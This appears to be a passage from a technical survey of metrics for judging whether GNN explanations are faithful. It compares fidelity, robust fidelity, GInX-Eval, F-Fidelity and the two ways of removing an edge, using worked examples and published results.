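| Unfaithfulness, zeroing features | low | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unfaithfulness, deleting edges | low | 0 | 0 | 1.15 |
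| Characterization score, probability | high | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| Characterization score, accuracy | high | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The characterization score for A is 2 × 0.7 × 1 / (0.7 + 1) = 0.82, and for C it is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / (0.7 + 0.3) = 0.42. Amara and colleagues defined the score using the accuracy versions, which separate C from the others even more.

None of these scores distinguishes the motif from the whole graph, so an explainer that simply returned its input would get the best available result in every row. The CF² paper mentions this for sufficiency, since the whole graph trivially preserves the prediction. The necessity scores, Fid+ and PN, have the same problem because they are computed by deleting the entire explanation at once, and deleting the whole graph also removes the motif. Azzolin and colleagues prove that these scores are insensitive to irrelevant edges in general. A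 faithfulness score therefore means little unless the size of the explanation is reported with it.

C's score differs between the two rows for unfaithfulness because the test changes, while the explanation and the GNN stay the same. The GNN in the example responds only to edges, so zeroing features has no effect on it, and C gets a perfect score of 0. If the test deletes edges instead, C's score is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8) = 1.15.

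Redundant evidence causes a different failure. Suppose a graph contains two houses and the GNN outputs 0.9 if at least one of them is complete. An explanation that marks one house is sufficient, but deleting it leaves the other house and the same prediction, so its Fid+ and characterization score are both 0. An explanation made of one edge from each house has a characterization score of 0.42 because deleting it breaks both houses, even though it doesn't contain a recognisable house.

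### One name, several scores

The names of these scores are less standard than the formulas. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) uses "explanation accuracy" for PS, the share of graphs for which the GNN makes the same prediction from the explanation alone. GraphXAI's "graph explanation accuracy" is the Jaccard score against a ground truth. An "explanation accuracy" of 0.9 could therefore measure either faithfulness or plausibility.

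It can even be unclear whether a higher score is better. The CF² paper counts the predictions that stay the same, so a high PS is good. Azzolin and colleagues describe PS in their text as how often the prediction changes, which would make a high value bad, but their table of metrics counts the predictions that stay the same. In language processing, a widely used score named "sufficiency" is lower for explanations that are more sufficient. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives its formula as the drop in the output when only the selected words remain. This is Fid- with words in place of edges and without the absolute value. The companion score, "comprehensiveness", corresponds to Fid+.

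The missing absolute value matters when the predicted probability is higher for the explanation alone than for the full graph. If the probability rises from 0.90 to 0.95, the signed score is −0.05, which appears better than a perfect score of 0, while the absolute version treats the rise as an error of 0.05.

### A common template

Behind the names, the scores have the same construction. Azzolin and colleagues showed that two choices determine each of them. One is a divergence $d$, which measures how far the output moves. The other is a distribution of allowed changes, which determines the graphs the test tries and how often it tries each one. The degree of sufficiency and the degree of necessity of an explanation R are then averages:

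$$\text{Suf}(R)=\mathbb{E}_{G'\sim p_R}\left[d\big(p(\cdot\mid G),\,p(\cdot\mid G')\big)\right]\qquad \text{Nec}(R)=\mathbb{E}_{G'\sim p_C}\left[d\big(p(\cdot\mid G),\,p(\cdot\mid G')\big)\right]$$

The distribution $p_R$ produces graphs that keep the explanation and change the complement, and $p_C$ produces graphs that keep the complement and change the explanation. A good explanation has a low Suf and a high Nec. The known metrics follow from particular choices:

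| Metric | Estimates | How it measures the change in output | Allowed changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithfulness | sufficiency | KL divergence | zero the features outside the explanation |
| Fid- | sufficiency | difference in the predicted class's probability | delete all edges and zero all features outside the explanation |
| Robust Fid- | sufficiency | same as Fid- | delete a random part of the complement |
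| PS | sufficiency | whether the predicted class stays the same | multiply the elements outside the explanation by their scores |
| Fid+ | necessity | difference in the predicted class's probability | delete all edges and zero all features in the explanation |
| Robust Fid+ | necessity | same as Fid+ | delete a random part of the explanation |
| PN | necessity | whether the predicted class changes | multiply the elements in the explanation by their scores |

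PS fits the template only as 1 − PS, because a divergence must be 0 when two outputs agree, whereas PS is 1.

Azzolin and colleagues convert Suf and Nec to a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better, using $e^{-\text{Suf}}$ and $1-e^{-\text{Nec}}$. They define the degree of faithfulness as the harmonic mean of the two. This score depends on the choice of $d$. If $d$ is the difference in the predicted class's probability, A gets 0.67 and C gets 0.50. If $d$ is the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences over all classes, A gets 0.86 and C gets 0.37 in the same experiment. Azzolin and colleagues acknowledge that a value such as 0.5 means different things for different metrics.

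### Why the metrics are not interchangeable

The paper's first proposition is that an explanation's degree of sufficiency can differ between two sets of allowed changes. Depending on the GNN and the graph, the difference can be as large as the divergence permits. A similar result holds for necessity.

The proof starts with an explanation that has perfect sufficiency under some distribution $p_R$, meaning that none of the graphs drawn from $p_R$ changes the output. If some graph outside that set also contains the explanation but gets a very different output, then a second distribution that always picks this graph makes sufficiency as bad as it can be.

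C shows this on a small scale. Its complement has 19 edges, five of which belong to the motif. Deleting the whole complement moves the probability by 0.7, while deleting one random edge of it moves the probability by 0.7 × 5/19 = 0.18 on average. Testing C only by deleting edges in the random part of the graph would give a score of 0, which would make C look perfect. Choosing tests selectively cannot make A look bad, because no graph that keeps the motif gets a low probability. The proposition requires at least one such graph, but Azzolin and co-authors consider this condition common in practice.

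An existence proof does not show that the metrics in use often disagree, but the paper argues that its construction resembles the real differences between them. Unfaithfulness changes features, Fid- deletes the whole complement of the explanation, and robust Fid- deletes a random part of it, so they test the model on largely different graphs.

Changing only the divergence matters less. If sufficiency is perfect under one proper divergence, it is perfect under all of them, because each is 0 only when the outputs are identical. But the difference in the predicted class's probability is not a proper divergence. For example, if a three-class output changes from (0.6, 0.4, 0) to (0.6, 0, 0.4), Fid- is 0 because the predicted class's probability is still 0.6, while the KL divergence is infinite.

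These results matter most when the party that supplies an explanation also tests it. A bank that must show that its explanations of loan decisions are faithful could choose the allowed changes that give them higher scores. Azzolin and colleagues conclude that such providers should have to disclose the divergence and the distribution along with the score.

They also suggest matching the strictness of the test to the stakes. The strictest test allows any change to the complement, including new nodes and edges, and suits settings where someone might tamper with the input. The loosest allows only deletions. An explanation that is strictly sufficient under the strictest test is also strictly sufficient under the loosest, but it may be impossible for any explanation to pass the strictest test. For example, if the test allows adding a complete ring to a house graph, the prediction may switch however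 well the explanation describes the GNN.

### The ranking on Motif2

Azzolin and colleagues looked for this effect on Motif2, a synthetic dataset of 24,000 graphs. Each graph consists of a base and one of three motifs (a house, a ring of five nodes or a shape called a crane), and the motif determines the label. One test set has the same kinds of base as the training graphs, and another has a kind that is absent from them.

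They compared LECI, GSAT and CIGA, three GNNs with built-in extractors. Both versions of the test deleted random edges, and one also replaced the complement with that of another graph from the same set. The table shows each model's normalised sufficiency on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over five training runs, with the spread between runs and the model's rank.

| Model | Familiar bases, replace and delete | Familiar bases, delete only | New base, replace and delete | New base, delete only |
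|---|---|---|---|---|
| LECI | 81 ± 3 (1st) | 82 ± 3 (2nd) | 83 ± 6 (2nd) | 88 ± 6 (1st) |
| GSAT | 78 ± 1 (2nd) | 84 ± 2 (1st) | 76 ± 2 (3rd) | 79 ± 3 (3rd) |
| CIGA | 65 ± 7 (3rd) | 73 ± 6 (3rd) | 85 ± 9 (1st) | 86 ± 3 (2nd) |

On both test sets, the ranking of the models depends on which changes to the graph the test allows. When the test replaces complements, LECI ranks first on familiar bases and CIGA ranks first on the new base. When it only deletes edges, GSAT ranks first on familiar bases and LECI ranks first on the new base.

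The evidence for these reversals is weak. The models that swap ranks are always within three points of each other and their spreads overlap, so another five runs might produce a different order. Switching between the two kinds of change never altered the ranking on two other datasets: Motif-Size, where the unfamiliar graphs have larger bases, and CMNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits in graph form.

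CIGA's rise is harder to attribute to chance. With deletions only, it is 11 points behind GSAT on familiar bases and 7 points ahead on the new one, and the spreads do not overlap in either case. But the new base also changes the graphs the models have to explain, so the rise is not purely an effect of the metric.

The absolute values show a more consistent pattern. The delete-only score is higher in all 18 pairs of results, across the three datasets, both test sets and all three models. The largest gap is 15 points, for CIGA on the unfamiliar graphs of Motif-Size. Sufficiency scores will therefore tend to be better in papers that only delete edges than in those that also replace complements, even for identical explanations. This makes it risky to compare scores across papers.

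### Disagreement outside graph learning

Shanklin and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement in explainable AI generally. Their preprint covers explanations that give each input feature a score or select a subset of features, which includes the masks and subgraphs used for GNNs. They write a faithfulness criterion as a functional with three parts:

$$\text{Faith}(e;x,s)=\mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\left[\ell(\omega;s)\right]$$

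Here $e$ is the explanation, $x$ the input and $s$ the model's score for the output in question. The first part, $\nu$, is a distribution over comparisons, each between the original input and a changed one. The second, $\ell$, is an assessment rule that defines a good response from the model. The third, $\mathcal{A}$, aggregates the assessments into one number.

The first two parts correspond roughly to the allowed changes and the divergence in the template for GNNs. That template always takes an average, so it has no counterpart to the third part. The third part allows the functional to include criteria such as faithfulness correlation, which checks whether the scores of the features we replace rise and fall with the change in output. A correlation depends on all the comparisons together, so it cannot be written as an average of separate assessments. The functional also covers infidelity,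 which treats an explanation's scores as predictions of how much the output will change and penalises the squared error.

Shanklin and co-authors call two criteria rank-non-equivalent if there is some model, input and pair of explanations that the two criteria rank in opposite orders. This differs from the proposition about GNNs, which concerns the size of the gap between two scores. A large gap is harmless if every explanation's score shifts by the same amount, but a reversal changes which explanation a user would choose. Ties do not count as reversals, so there is none among A, B and C, which all have the same Fid+ score. There is one in the graph with two houses, where Fid- ranks the complete house above the two stray edges and Fid+ ranks it below them.

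The preprint proves rank non-equivalence using an input with four features and a model score of 20. Three explanations score the features differently, and each explanation's selected subset consists of its two highest-scoring features.

| Explanation (feature scores) | Selected features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
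| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A different explanation scores best on each criterion. The first explanation exactly predicts the effect of removing each single feature, so its infidelity is 0. But features 1 and 2 alone give a score of only 1 out of 20, so they are the least sufficient of the three selected subsets. The results differ because the criteria test different claims about the same model, not because of measurement error.

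Shanklin and colleagues argue that this is the normal situation. Marking a subset of features can mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to produce it. Which meaning is intended, and therefore which criterion applies, has to be decided by how the explanation will be used. Their example is the reasons that US lenders must give for refusing credit. Suppose that a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4 points, but only in combination, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the high credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. SubgraphX also ranks subgraphs by Shapley values, so a similar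 question arises for its explanations.

For GNNs, the weights in the characterization score make this choice explicit. In the CF² paper's results on molecules, GNNExplainer scores 0.83 and Gem 0.80 when necessity and sufficiency count equally, and both return 15 edges. If necessity gets a weight of 0.7, perhaps because a chemist wants to know which bonds to alter, Gem scores higher, at 0.81 to GNNExplainer's 0.78.

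## What removing part of a graph does to the score

Fidelity scores depend on a GNN's output for graphs with missing edges. This is harmless in the running example, because the GNN's rule covers every possible graph. But a trained GNN learned from complete molecules or networks. Fragments of these are out-of-distribution graphs, so its output on them may be arbitrary. If deleting an explanation changes the output, this may be because we removed important edges, or only because the remaining graph is unlike anything in the training data.

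Suppose we change the example so that every training graph has about 20 edges, and the GNN learns to give "house" a probability of 0.9 only if the motif is complete and the graph has at least 10 edges. Otherwise, the probability is 0.2. The edge minimum makes no difference on ordinary graphs, but the motif alone has only six edges, so its probability drops to 0.2 and it fails the sufficiency test.

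| Explanation | Fid+ | Fid- with the old rule | Fid- with the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (the motif) | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| B (the whole graph) | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| C (one motif edge) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The correct explanation now gets the same scores as a single edge, and the whole graph scores better than either. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) constructs a similar case mathematically. Its classifier gives a positive prediction if the graph contains a ring through all the nodes, unless the graph has unusually few edges. The ring is the best possible explanation, yet a positive prediction changes both when we delete the ring and when we keep only the ring, so Fid+ minus Fid- is 0.

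*GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) looked for the problem in trained models. On MUTAG, the GNN's internal representations of fragments that explain toxicity were closer to those of non-toxic molecules, and the GNN classified the fragments as non-toxic. The paper also measured the faithfulness, defined as 1 minus Fid-, of three artificial explainers: Truth returns the ground truth, Random gives each edge a random score, and Inverse marks everything except the ground truth. Random scored highest on BA-2Motifs, and Inverse scored highest by a wide margin on a set of handwritten zeros and ones in graph form.

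Explanation size may also have caused those two results. Amara and colleagues scored the artificial explainers on their complete masks. Random gives nearly every edge some weight, and on the digits Inverse keeps the roughly 76% of edges outside the ground truth. Both therefore keep much more of the graph than Truth does, and larger explanations tend to look more sufficient. The MUTAG fragments are better evidence for the out-of-distribution objection.

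### Retraining on the cut graphs

GInX-Eval deals with the objection by making the cut graphs part of the training data. It adapts ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), a test that Hooker and colleagues designed for image classifiers. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the explainer on every graph and rank the edges by score.
2. Delete the top fraction t of the ranked edges from all training and test graphs.
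3. Continue training the GNN on the cut training graphs.
4. Measure its accuracy on the cut test graphs.
5. Repeat with larger values of t, starting each time from a ranking of the original edges.

The score at each level is the error rate after retraining:

$$\text{GInX}(t)=1-\text{TestAcc}(t)$$

If the retrained GNN still classifies well, it did not need the deleted edges. If its accuracy falls, the edges held information that it could not find elsewhere. A companion score, EdgeRank, gives more credit when the fall comes early:

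$$\text{EdgeRank}=\sum_{t=0,\,0.1,\dots,\,0.8}(1-t)\,\big(\text{GInX}(t+0.1)-\text{GInX}(t)\big)$$

For instance, if removing the top 10% of edges lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%, EdgeRank is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. If the same drop happens only when the share of edges removed rises from 80% to 90%, EdgeRank is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

To check the procedure, Amara and colleagues made a dataset called BA-HouseGrid, in which each graph contains either houses or grids. They avoided BA-2Motifs here because a house contains the five-node ring. With retraining, accuracy fell sharply once they had deleted 10% of the edges in Truth's order, began to fall after 20% in Random's order, and did not fall at all in Inverse's order. Without retraining, accuracy fell for all three. Inverse's top-ranked edges are irrelevant to the label, so its drop is the clearest sign that cutting a graph can by itself lower a GNN's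 accuracy.

The procedure was less successful at separating good explainers from bad ones. On every dataset except Benzene, where the label is whether a molecule contains a benzene ring, deleting edges at random reduced the retrained GNN's performance about as much as deleting the ground truth. Amara and colleagues suggest that informative edges are strongly correlated, so losing a few of them is enough to reduce performance. This is plausible in the running example, where deleting two of the 20 edges at random breaks the motif 52% of the time and deleting six breaks it 92% of the time.

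When random guessing does about as well as the correct answer, failing to beat it is weak evidence against an explainer. This applies to the paper's most striking claim, that Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion (which scores an edge by deleting it and measuring the change), RCExplainer and PGExplainer are no better than random guessing. The paper also contradicts itself on RCExplainer and PGExplainer, which it later describes as performing well on the GInX score.

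Retraining is also slow. One round took 23.9 seconds for a GIN on BA-2Motifs and 225.1 seconds on the digits. With ten levels of deletion and five random seeds, each explainer takes about 20 minutes on BA-2Motifs and three hours on the digits. Amara and colleagues recommend GInX-Eval for validating other metrics and ground-truth explanations, not for routine use.

Retraining also has a flaw that more computing power would not fix: the pattern of deletions can reveal the label. Rong and colleagues raised this objection against ROAR, and *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) repeats it. If an explainer deletes edges near the centre of every house graph and near the fringe of every ring graph, the retrained GNN could learn to tell the classes apart by where edges are missing. Its accuracy would stay high, and the explainer would look uninformative even if it had deleted exactly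 the edges that the original GNN used.

More fundamentally, the retrained GNN is a different model. Suppose a graph contains two equally good clues and the original GNN uses only one. If we delete that clue, the retrained GNN can learn to use the other. GInX-Eval then measures whether the task requires the deleted edges, not whether the original model relied on them.

### Deleting a small random part

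Robust fidelity leaves the GNN alone and makes smaller cuts. Zheng and colleagues wanted a score that would work for a model that nobody can retrain, for example because users only have access to its outputs. Instead of deleting a whole explanation, they delete a random part of it, and instead of deleting the whole complement, they keep most of it. Write $E_\alpha(\cdot)$ for a random selection that includes each edge with probability α. For N graphs $G_i$ with labels $y_i$ and explanations $S_i$, the scores are

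$$\text{Fid}^+_{\alpha_1}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(p(y_i\mid G_i)-\mathbb{E}\big[p(y_i\mid G_i\setminus E_{\alpha_1}(S_i))\big]\Big)$$

$$\text{Fid}^-_{\alpha_2}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(p(y_i\mid G_i)-\mathbb{E}\big[p(y_i\mid S_i\cup E_{\alpha_2}(G_i\setminus S_i))\big]\Big)$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random selections. A third score subtracts the second from the first. Setting α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0 gives the plain fidelity scores, except that these versions keep the sign of the change. At the other extreme, α₁ = 0 and α₂ = 1, we delete nothing, so there is no out-of-distribution problem but every explanation scores 0.

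By default, α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 0.9. For each graph, the algorithm deletes about 10% of the explanation's edges, runs the GNN and records the fall in probability. It does this 50 times and averages the results. For the other score, it keeps the explanation and about 90% of the other edges, again 50 times.

With the GNN that requires at least 10 edges, these settings put the motif back ahead of the single edge:

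| Explanation | Robust Fid+ | Robust Fid- | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (the motif) | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| B (the whole graph) | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| C (one motif edge) | 0.07 | 0.29 | −0.22 |

The cut graphs almost always keep more than 10 edges, so the extra condition no longer interferes. For A, the chance of deleting at least one of six edges is 1 − 0.9⁶ = 47%, and 47% of 0.7 is 0.33. The whole graph still gets the same score as the motif, a limitation that Zheng and colleagues call inherent.

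Ten per cent of a six-edge motif is less than one edge. The definition above still works in this case because it treats each edge separately, but *F-Fidelity* describes the same metric as deleting a fixed number of elements, rounded down. At the default setting, that number would be zero for any explanation with fewer than ten edges, including the motif here and the two-edge NO₂ group in MUTAG. Two implementations of "robust fidelity" could therefore give very different scores to a small explanation.

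### How robust fidelity was validated

Testing a metric requires explanations whose correct order is already known. Zheng and colleagues made them from the ground-truth motif by removing between 0 and 90% of its edges and adding between 0 and 90% of the edges outside it, with 10 random candidates for each combination. They determined the correct order by edit distance, the number of edges by which a candidate differs from the motif.

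They then computed the Spearman correlation between each score and the edit distance. Spearman correlation compares two rankings on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (identical). As the edit distance increases, a good Fid+ should fall and a good Fid- should rise, so their ideal correlations are −1 and 1 respectively. Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid are node-classification datasets with rings or grids attached to a tree.

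| GNN | Dataset | Fid+ | Robust Fid+ | Fid- | Robust Fid- |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Tree-Cycles | 0.23 | −0.99 | −0.21 | 0.99 |
| GCN | Tree-Grid | 0.10 | −1.00 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| GCN | BA-2Motifs | −0.92 | −1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| GCN | MUTAG | −0.19 | −1.00 | −0.28 | 1.00 |
| GIN | Tree-Cycles | 0.20 | −1.00 | −0.23 | 1.00 |
| GIN | Tree-Grid | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.99 |
| GIN | BA-2Motifs | −0.84 | −1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
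| GIN | MUTAG | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The robust scores are almost perfect in seven of the eight rows, while the plain scores are often close to useless. For the GIN on Tree-Grid, both kinds rank the explanations backwards. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the GIN generalises poorly on this task, but that is hard to believe because they report a test accuracy of 97% for it, higher than the GCN's 94%. Perhaps the GIN classified the nodes without using the whole grid. If so, the edit distance would be the wrong standard, and the scores might not be wrong.

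That possibility applies to the whole experiment, because Zheng and colleagues' only evidence that the GNNs use the ground truth is the models' accuracy. They also computed the near-perfect correlations separately for each amount of added material, so the correlations show that the scores detect missing motif edges, but not that they detect superfluous edges.

The settings also matter. On Tree-Cycles, the correlation for robust Fid+ became positive once α₁ exceeded 0.2, so deleting slightly more of the explanation reversed the ranking. The defaults are the values that worked best in comparisons with the ground truth on these datasets, which someone with a new dataset and no ground truth cannot repeat.

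The repair worked on one BA-2Motifs graph with two candidate explanations, the motif and a wrong explanation 10 edits away from it. Plain Fid+ scored them almost the same, at −0.012 for the motif and −0.010 for the wrong explanation, and plain Fid- slightly favoured the wrong one. Robust Fid+ was 0.169 for the motif and 0.009 for the wrong explanation, and robust Fid- was 0.002 and 0.103, so both robust scores clearly favoured the motif.

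Sampling adds a moderate amount of computing time. Scoring the ground-truth explanations for a GCN on BA-2Motifs took 48.97 seconds with sampling, about 16 times as long as the 2.98 seconds for plain fidelity. On MUTAG, the times were 302.38 and 56.91 seconds. The average scores hardly changed when Zheng and colleagues varied the number of samples from 10 to 100, so fewer than 50 are probably enough.

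### Fine-tuning on random masks

A year later, in *F-Fidelity*, much the same team identified two weaknesses in robust fidelity. A GNN may be unreliable even after a small part of the graph is removed, and when an explanation is very large, 10% of it is a lot to remove. Zheng and colleagues therefore combined the two earlier ideas, retraining and random deletion.

F-Fidelity starts by copying the model and fine-tuning the copy on inputs with a random part missing, up to a fraction β of each input. These masks have nothing to do with any explainer. They therefore cannot leak the label in the way that ROAR's deletions can, and one fine-tuned copy serves for every explainer under comparison. The evaluation then uses the robust scores on the copy, but never deletes more than the copy encountered during fine-tuning. For an input with m elements and an explanation of size s, the share to delete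 from the explanation is

$$\alpha^+=\min\left(\alpha^+_{orig},\ \frac{\beta m}{s}\right)$$

where $\alpha^+_{orig}$ is the share that the user asked for. A matching limit with m − s in place of s applies to the complement.

The cap also usefully makes the score fall as an explanation fills up with irrelevant edges, so the score can separate the motif from the whole graph, which robust fidelity could not do. In the 20-edge graph with β = 0.1 and $\alpha^+_{orig}$ = 0.5, at most two edges can be deleted. We assume for now that the fine-tuned copy still requires the complete motif. Deleting two of A's six edges then always changes the prediction. For an explanation made of the motif and six other edges, deleting two of the 12 changes the prediction 77% of the time, and for B, deleting two of 20 changes it only 52% of the time.

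Zheng and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the explainer ranks elements correctly and the important ones form distinct tiers, the score rises on average until the explanation includes the whole top tier, and eventually falls as more elements are added. The turning point can therefore indicate how large the explanation should be.

However, the assumption about the copy may fail. Fine-tuning on randomly cut house graphs trains the copy to predict "house" even when the motif is damaged, which would happen in about half of all cases with two deletions. The copy would probably become less sensitive to missing motif edges than the model we set out to explain, and its scores would reflect that difference.

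To test the metrics, Zheng and colleagues again created explanations with a known order of quality. This time they replaced increasing shares of an established explainer's output with noise, assuming that more noise makes an explanation worse. They did this at 19 explanation sizes, from 5% to 95% of the input. The table shows how each metric's version of Fid+ correlated with the amount of noise for an image classifier, using a score that combines all sizes. The ideal correlation is −1.

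| Images | Explainer | Plain fidelity | ROAR | Robust fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | SmoothGrad Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | SmoothGrad Squared | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

F-Fidelity did best overall, but it clearly beat robust fidelity in only one case in the table, Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100. ROAR, the method on which GInX-Eval is based, ranked those explanations almost exactly backwards. On text, all the metrics tested, including plain fidelity, gave nearly perfect rankings because the language models handled missing words well. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend first measuring a model's accuracy on randomly masked inputs, and using plain fidelity if the accuracy doesn't drop much.

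The main experiments cover images, time series and text, so they provide little evidence of how well F-Fidelity works for GNNs. Deleting an edge can disconnect a graph, while blanking out a pixel has no equivalent effect on an image. *RAW-Explainer* (2025), which explains predictions of missing links in knowledge graphs (networks of facts about people, places and other entities), points to another difficulty. Explanations of these predictions usually lie within one small neighbourhood, whereas uniform random deletions are spread over the whole graph. A model fine-tuned on scattered deletions may still be unreliable when the deletions are all close together.

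### Giving less weight to unusual graphs

In 2023, Fang and co-authors proposed a different repair called OAR (OOD-resistant Adversarial Robustness). According to *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* (2024), OAR starts from the smallest change to the complement that would alter the prediction. An explanation is considered better when that change has to be larger.

Searching for the smallest harmful change is hard, so OAR changes the complement at random instead. It then weights the resulting graphs to keep the evaluation close to the original data distribution. In the example with the 10-edge condition, a six-edge fragment would ideally get almost no weight, so the GNN's odd response to it would hardly affect A's score.

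Unlike GInX-Eval and F-Fidelity, OAR does not need to retrain the GNN. But its result depends on how well the weighting detects unusual graphs, and detecting them is difficult. OAR also keeps the explanation fixed, so it tests sufficiency but not necessity.

### Two ways to remove an edge

All of these repairs assume we know what it means to remove an edge. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) distinguishes two meanings. Structural deletion takes the edge out of the graph and recalculates everything that depends on the graph's shape, such as each node's number of neighbours. Message suppression keeps the edge but sets its message to zero.

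Consider a node v with three neighbours, a, b and c, whose messages are 3, 6 and 9. The layer multiplies each message by 1 divided by the number of neighbours, then adds the results, so v receives (3 + 6 + 9)/3 = 6. Now remove the edges from a and b:

| Method | Coefficient on c's message | v receives | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 1/3 | 6 | |
| Structural deletion | 1 | 9 | +3 |
| Message suppression | 1/3 | 3 | −3 |

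Structural deletion and suppression both remove the messages from a and b, but one raises the result and the other lowers it. After structural deletion, c is v's only neighbour, so its message counts in full. After suppression, v still has three neighbours in the graph, so c's message counts for a third.

Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the two methods always give the same result if every layer meets two conditions and the readout uses only the nodes' final numbers. First, adding a zero message must not change the pooled result. This is true of a sum but not of an average, because the zero message still counts in the denominator. Second, the coefficients on the remaining messages must not depend on which other edges exist.

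GIN meets both conditions because it adds up the messages with a coefficient of 1. In the example, v would receive 18 from the full graph and 9 after either kind of removal. The GCN fails the second condition because its coefficients depend on the number of edges at each node. GATv2 also fails it because its attention gives each neighbour a learned share of a fixed total, so when one neighbour is removed, the others' shares grow.

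For layers that add up messages, the difference at the first layer has an exact formula:

$$\Delta_v=\sum_{u\ \text{remaining}}\big[c_{uv}(\text{after deletion})-c_{uv}(\text{before})\big]\,\psi_{uv}$$

Here $\psi_{uv}$ is the message from u to v and $c_{uv}$ is its coefficient. In the example, the formula gives (1 − 1/3) × 9 = 6, the gap between 9 and 3. The removed edges do not appear in the formula, so the whole difference comes from the edges we kept.

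Amara and colleagues had already found a related effect in GInX-Eval. When they set the weights of marked edges to zero instead of deleting the edges, accuracy typically changed by around 0.01 rather than 0.1. One of their GNNs, a variant of GIN, adds a transformed edge weight to the neighbour's features, so an edge with a weight of zero still carries those features.

### Building with one method and testing with the other

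Many explainers also remove or weaken edges while they construct an explanation, so the choice of removal method arises there as well as in evaluation. PyTorch Geometric, a widely used software library, implements GNNExplainer with message suppression, in which the mask weakens each message after the layer has calculated its coefficients. A researcher who runs that code and then computes fidelity by deleting edges is using one method to construct the explanation and another to evaluate it.

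To measure the effect of switching between the two kinds of removal, Di Mauro and colleagues built a version of Integrated Gradients for each and used both versions to rank the edges of the same graphs. They treated each edge as two arcs, one for each direction a message can travel. They then removed the top-ranked 10%, 20% and so on up to 50% of the arcs, and recorded the fall in the logit, which is the predicted class's raw score before conversion to a probability. The ranking's deletion score is the area under the curve of this fall plotted against the share of arcs removed.

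Each ranking gets a score under both kinds of removal, which makes four scores per graph. In $F_{SM}$, for example, the first letter says that the ranking comes from structural deletion (S), and the second that the test used message suppression (M). Three comparisons summarise them:

$$C_S=F_{SS}-F_{MS}\qquad C_M=F_{MM}-F_{SM}\qquad D=C_S+C_M$$

$C_S$ is positive if the deletion-based ranking does better when the test deletes edges. $C_M$ is positive if the suppression-based ranking does better when the test suppresses messages. The interaction D is positive if matching the ranking to the test helps on balance. D can be positive even when one ranking does better on both tests.

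The experiment covered 22 combinations ("cells") of nine datasets and three types of GNN. For each cell, the team trained 40 models, using 10 random seeds at each depth from two to five layers, and explained up to 50 test graphs per model. The nine GIN cells served as a control because theory predicts no difference for them, and the largest difference measured was about 0.000009. Of the other 13 cells, the team excluded two because their models had learned little more than to predict the most common class. That left eight cells with GCNs and three with GATv2.

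The interaction was positive in 10 of the 11 cells, and in each of those 10 it had the same sign for all ten seeds. In nine cells, each ranking won under its own kind of removal. Five of the cells show the range of results:

| Dataset | GNN | $C_S$ | $C_M$ | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-MultiShapes | GCN | 1.491 | 1.632 | 3.123 |
| Mutagenicity | GCN | 0.892 | 0.222 | 1.114 |
| Mutagenicity | GATv2 | 0.168 | 0.107 | 0.275 |
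| Synth-Dist | GCN | −0.112 | 1.243 | 1.131 |
| BA-2Motifs | GCN | −0.548 | 0.285 | −0.263 |

On Synth-Dist, where the label depends on the distance between two houses, the suppression-based ranking did better in both tests, but by a much larger margin when the test also used suppression. BA-2Motifs is the exception because its interval for D runs from −0.561 to 0.064, which leaves the sign uncertain. The estimate also changed from 0.43 with two layers to −0.92 with four.

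In those nine cells, the winner depends on which kind of removal the tester chose, although both rankings come from the same method and explain the same GNN. A published comparison could therefore favour one explainer only because it uses the same definition of removal as the test.

Di Mauro and colleagues also tried using the probability of the predicted class instead of its logit. The interaction on BA-2Motifs became positive, while the interaction on SPMotif, another synthetic dataset, was no longer clear. When both directions of an edge were removed together, the interaction was positive in all 11 cells, and in each cell both rankings performed best under their own kind of removal.

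The results for GNNExplainer are weaker. When one mask was built for each kind of removal, each mask scored better than the other under its own kind in only four of the 11 cells. Repeated runs on the same graph often gave different results, which makes any consistent advantage harder to detect. When the team took rankings from the standard implementation and changed only the test, the score changed clearly in seven cells, five times in favour of suppression and twice in favour of deletion. The choice of test affects GNNExplainer's scores, but there is no good evidence that matching the test to the explainer generally improves them.

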